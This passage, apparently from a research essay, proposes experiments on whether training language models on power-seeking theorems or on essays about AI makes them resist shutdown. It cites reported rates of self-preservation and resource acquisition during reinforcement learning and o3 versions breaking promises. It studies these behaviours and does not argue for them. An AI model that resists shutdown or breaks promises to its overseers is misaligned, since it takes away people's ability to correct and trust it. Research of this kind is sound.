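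Training data rarely presents the theorems in symbols alone. The title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* sounds like a prediction about machines, and the paper discusses agents that avoid deactivation. Essays about the paper go further and predict what future AI systems will do. A model trained on all this text learns a description of AI along with the theorem. Even the words "agent" and "shutdown" in a proof could affect weights that the model also uses when it acts.

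No published study appears to have trained a model on the theorems and then measured whether it seeks power. Such a test would need several copies of one model, each trained on the same amount of a different text:

| Training text | If imitation or self-description matters | If means-end reasoning matters |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated theorems about permutations | Baseline | Baseline |
| The power-seeking theorems in bare symbols | No change | More power-seeking where the theorems apply |
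| The same theorems with words such as "agent" and "shutdown" | Perhaps a small change | More power-seeking where the theorems apply |
| Theorems about environments where most objectives favour shutdown | Perhaps a small change | Less power-seeking in those environments |
| Essays predicting that AI will seek power, without proofs | More power-seeking in general | More, if the essays explain why power is useful |

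The fourth text uses the idea of opposed beliefs without teaching the model anything false. For the robot in the hall, pressing the switch is optimal in four of the six orders when the discount rate is below one half. A model that reasons from means to ends should detect whether a task rewards patience, but one imitating a power-hungry machine probably wouldn't.

The experimenters would first test every copy on the theorems it had read, including with new mazes. If a copy failed, we could learn very little from seeing no change in its behaviour. Each copy would then answer Tice and colleagues' questions and carry out tasks in which it could interfere with its own shutdown, both before and after identical post-training. To separate imitation from self-description, the experimenters could write some of the essays about the model by name and others about a fictional AI, then test the model under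 both names.

The comparisons would have to be between models at the same stage of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, 2026) tracked one model on a test of behaviour such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. The rate of such behaviour was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, 46.1% after about 200 steps and 11.8% at the end. Ordinary training can therefore move the rate by much more than the six points that Tice and colleagues got from stories about bad AIs. Jose and Stastny's four runs under identical conditions also differed by as much as 0.18 on their scale, so an experiment with one run per text could easily miss a small effect or find one that isn't there.

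Tice and colleagues have released their models, including the one trained on little text about AI. That model would be a good starting point because it should have learned fewer associations with words like "shutdown". It is probably too small to follow the proofs, though, so the experiment would also need a larger model.

### Why this doesn't contradict the theorems

Let p_d(X | θ) be the decision procedure that results from training on text d. These experiments measure how p_d changes when d changes, but the theorems are about a given procedure and do not cover that change. If training on a proof made a harmless model resist shutdown, the theorems would still be true, and they would apply to the new procedure if it met their conditions. The independence argument would also still hold, because its conclusion is only that a system can prove the theorems without seeking power.

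We can also treat the documents as the parameter of the training process. Højmark and colleagues' two sets are then permutations of each other, because they swap what the grader and the leadership prefer. The swap changes the late version of o3 from usually breaking its promise to usually keeping it, while the early version usually keeps its promise either way. In this small respect, more training made the process easier to redirect, as Turner and Tadepalli speculated it would. But the swap produces no majority in either direction, because there is only one outcome on each side. Whether training makes a model more likely to break promises depends on which documents people actually give it.
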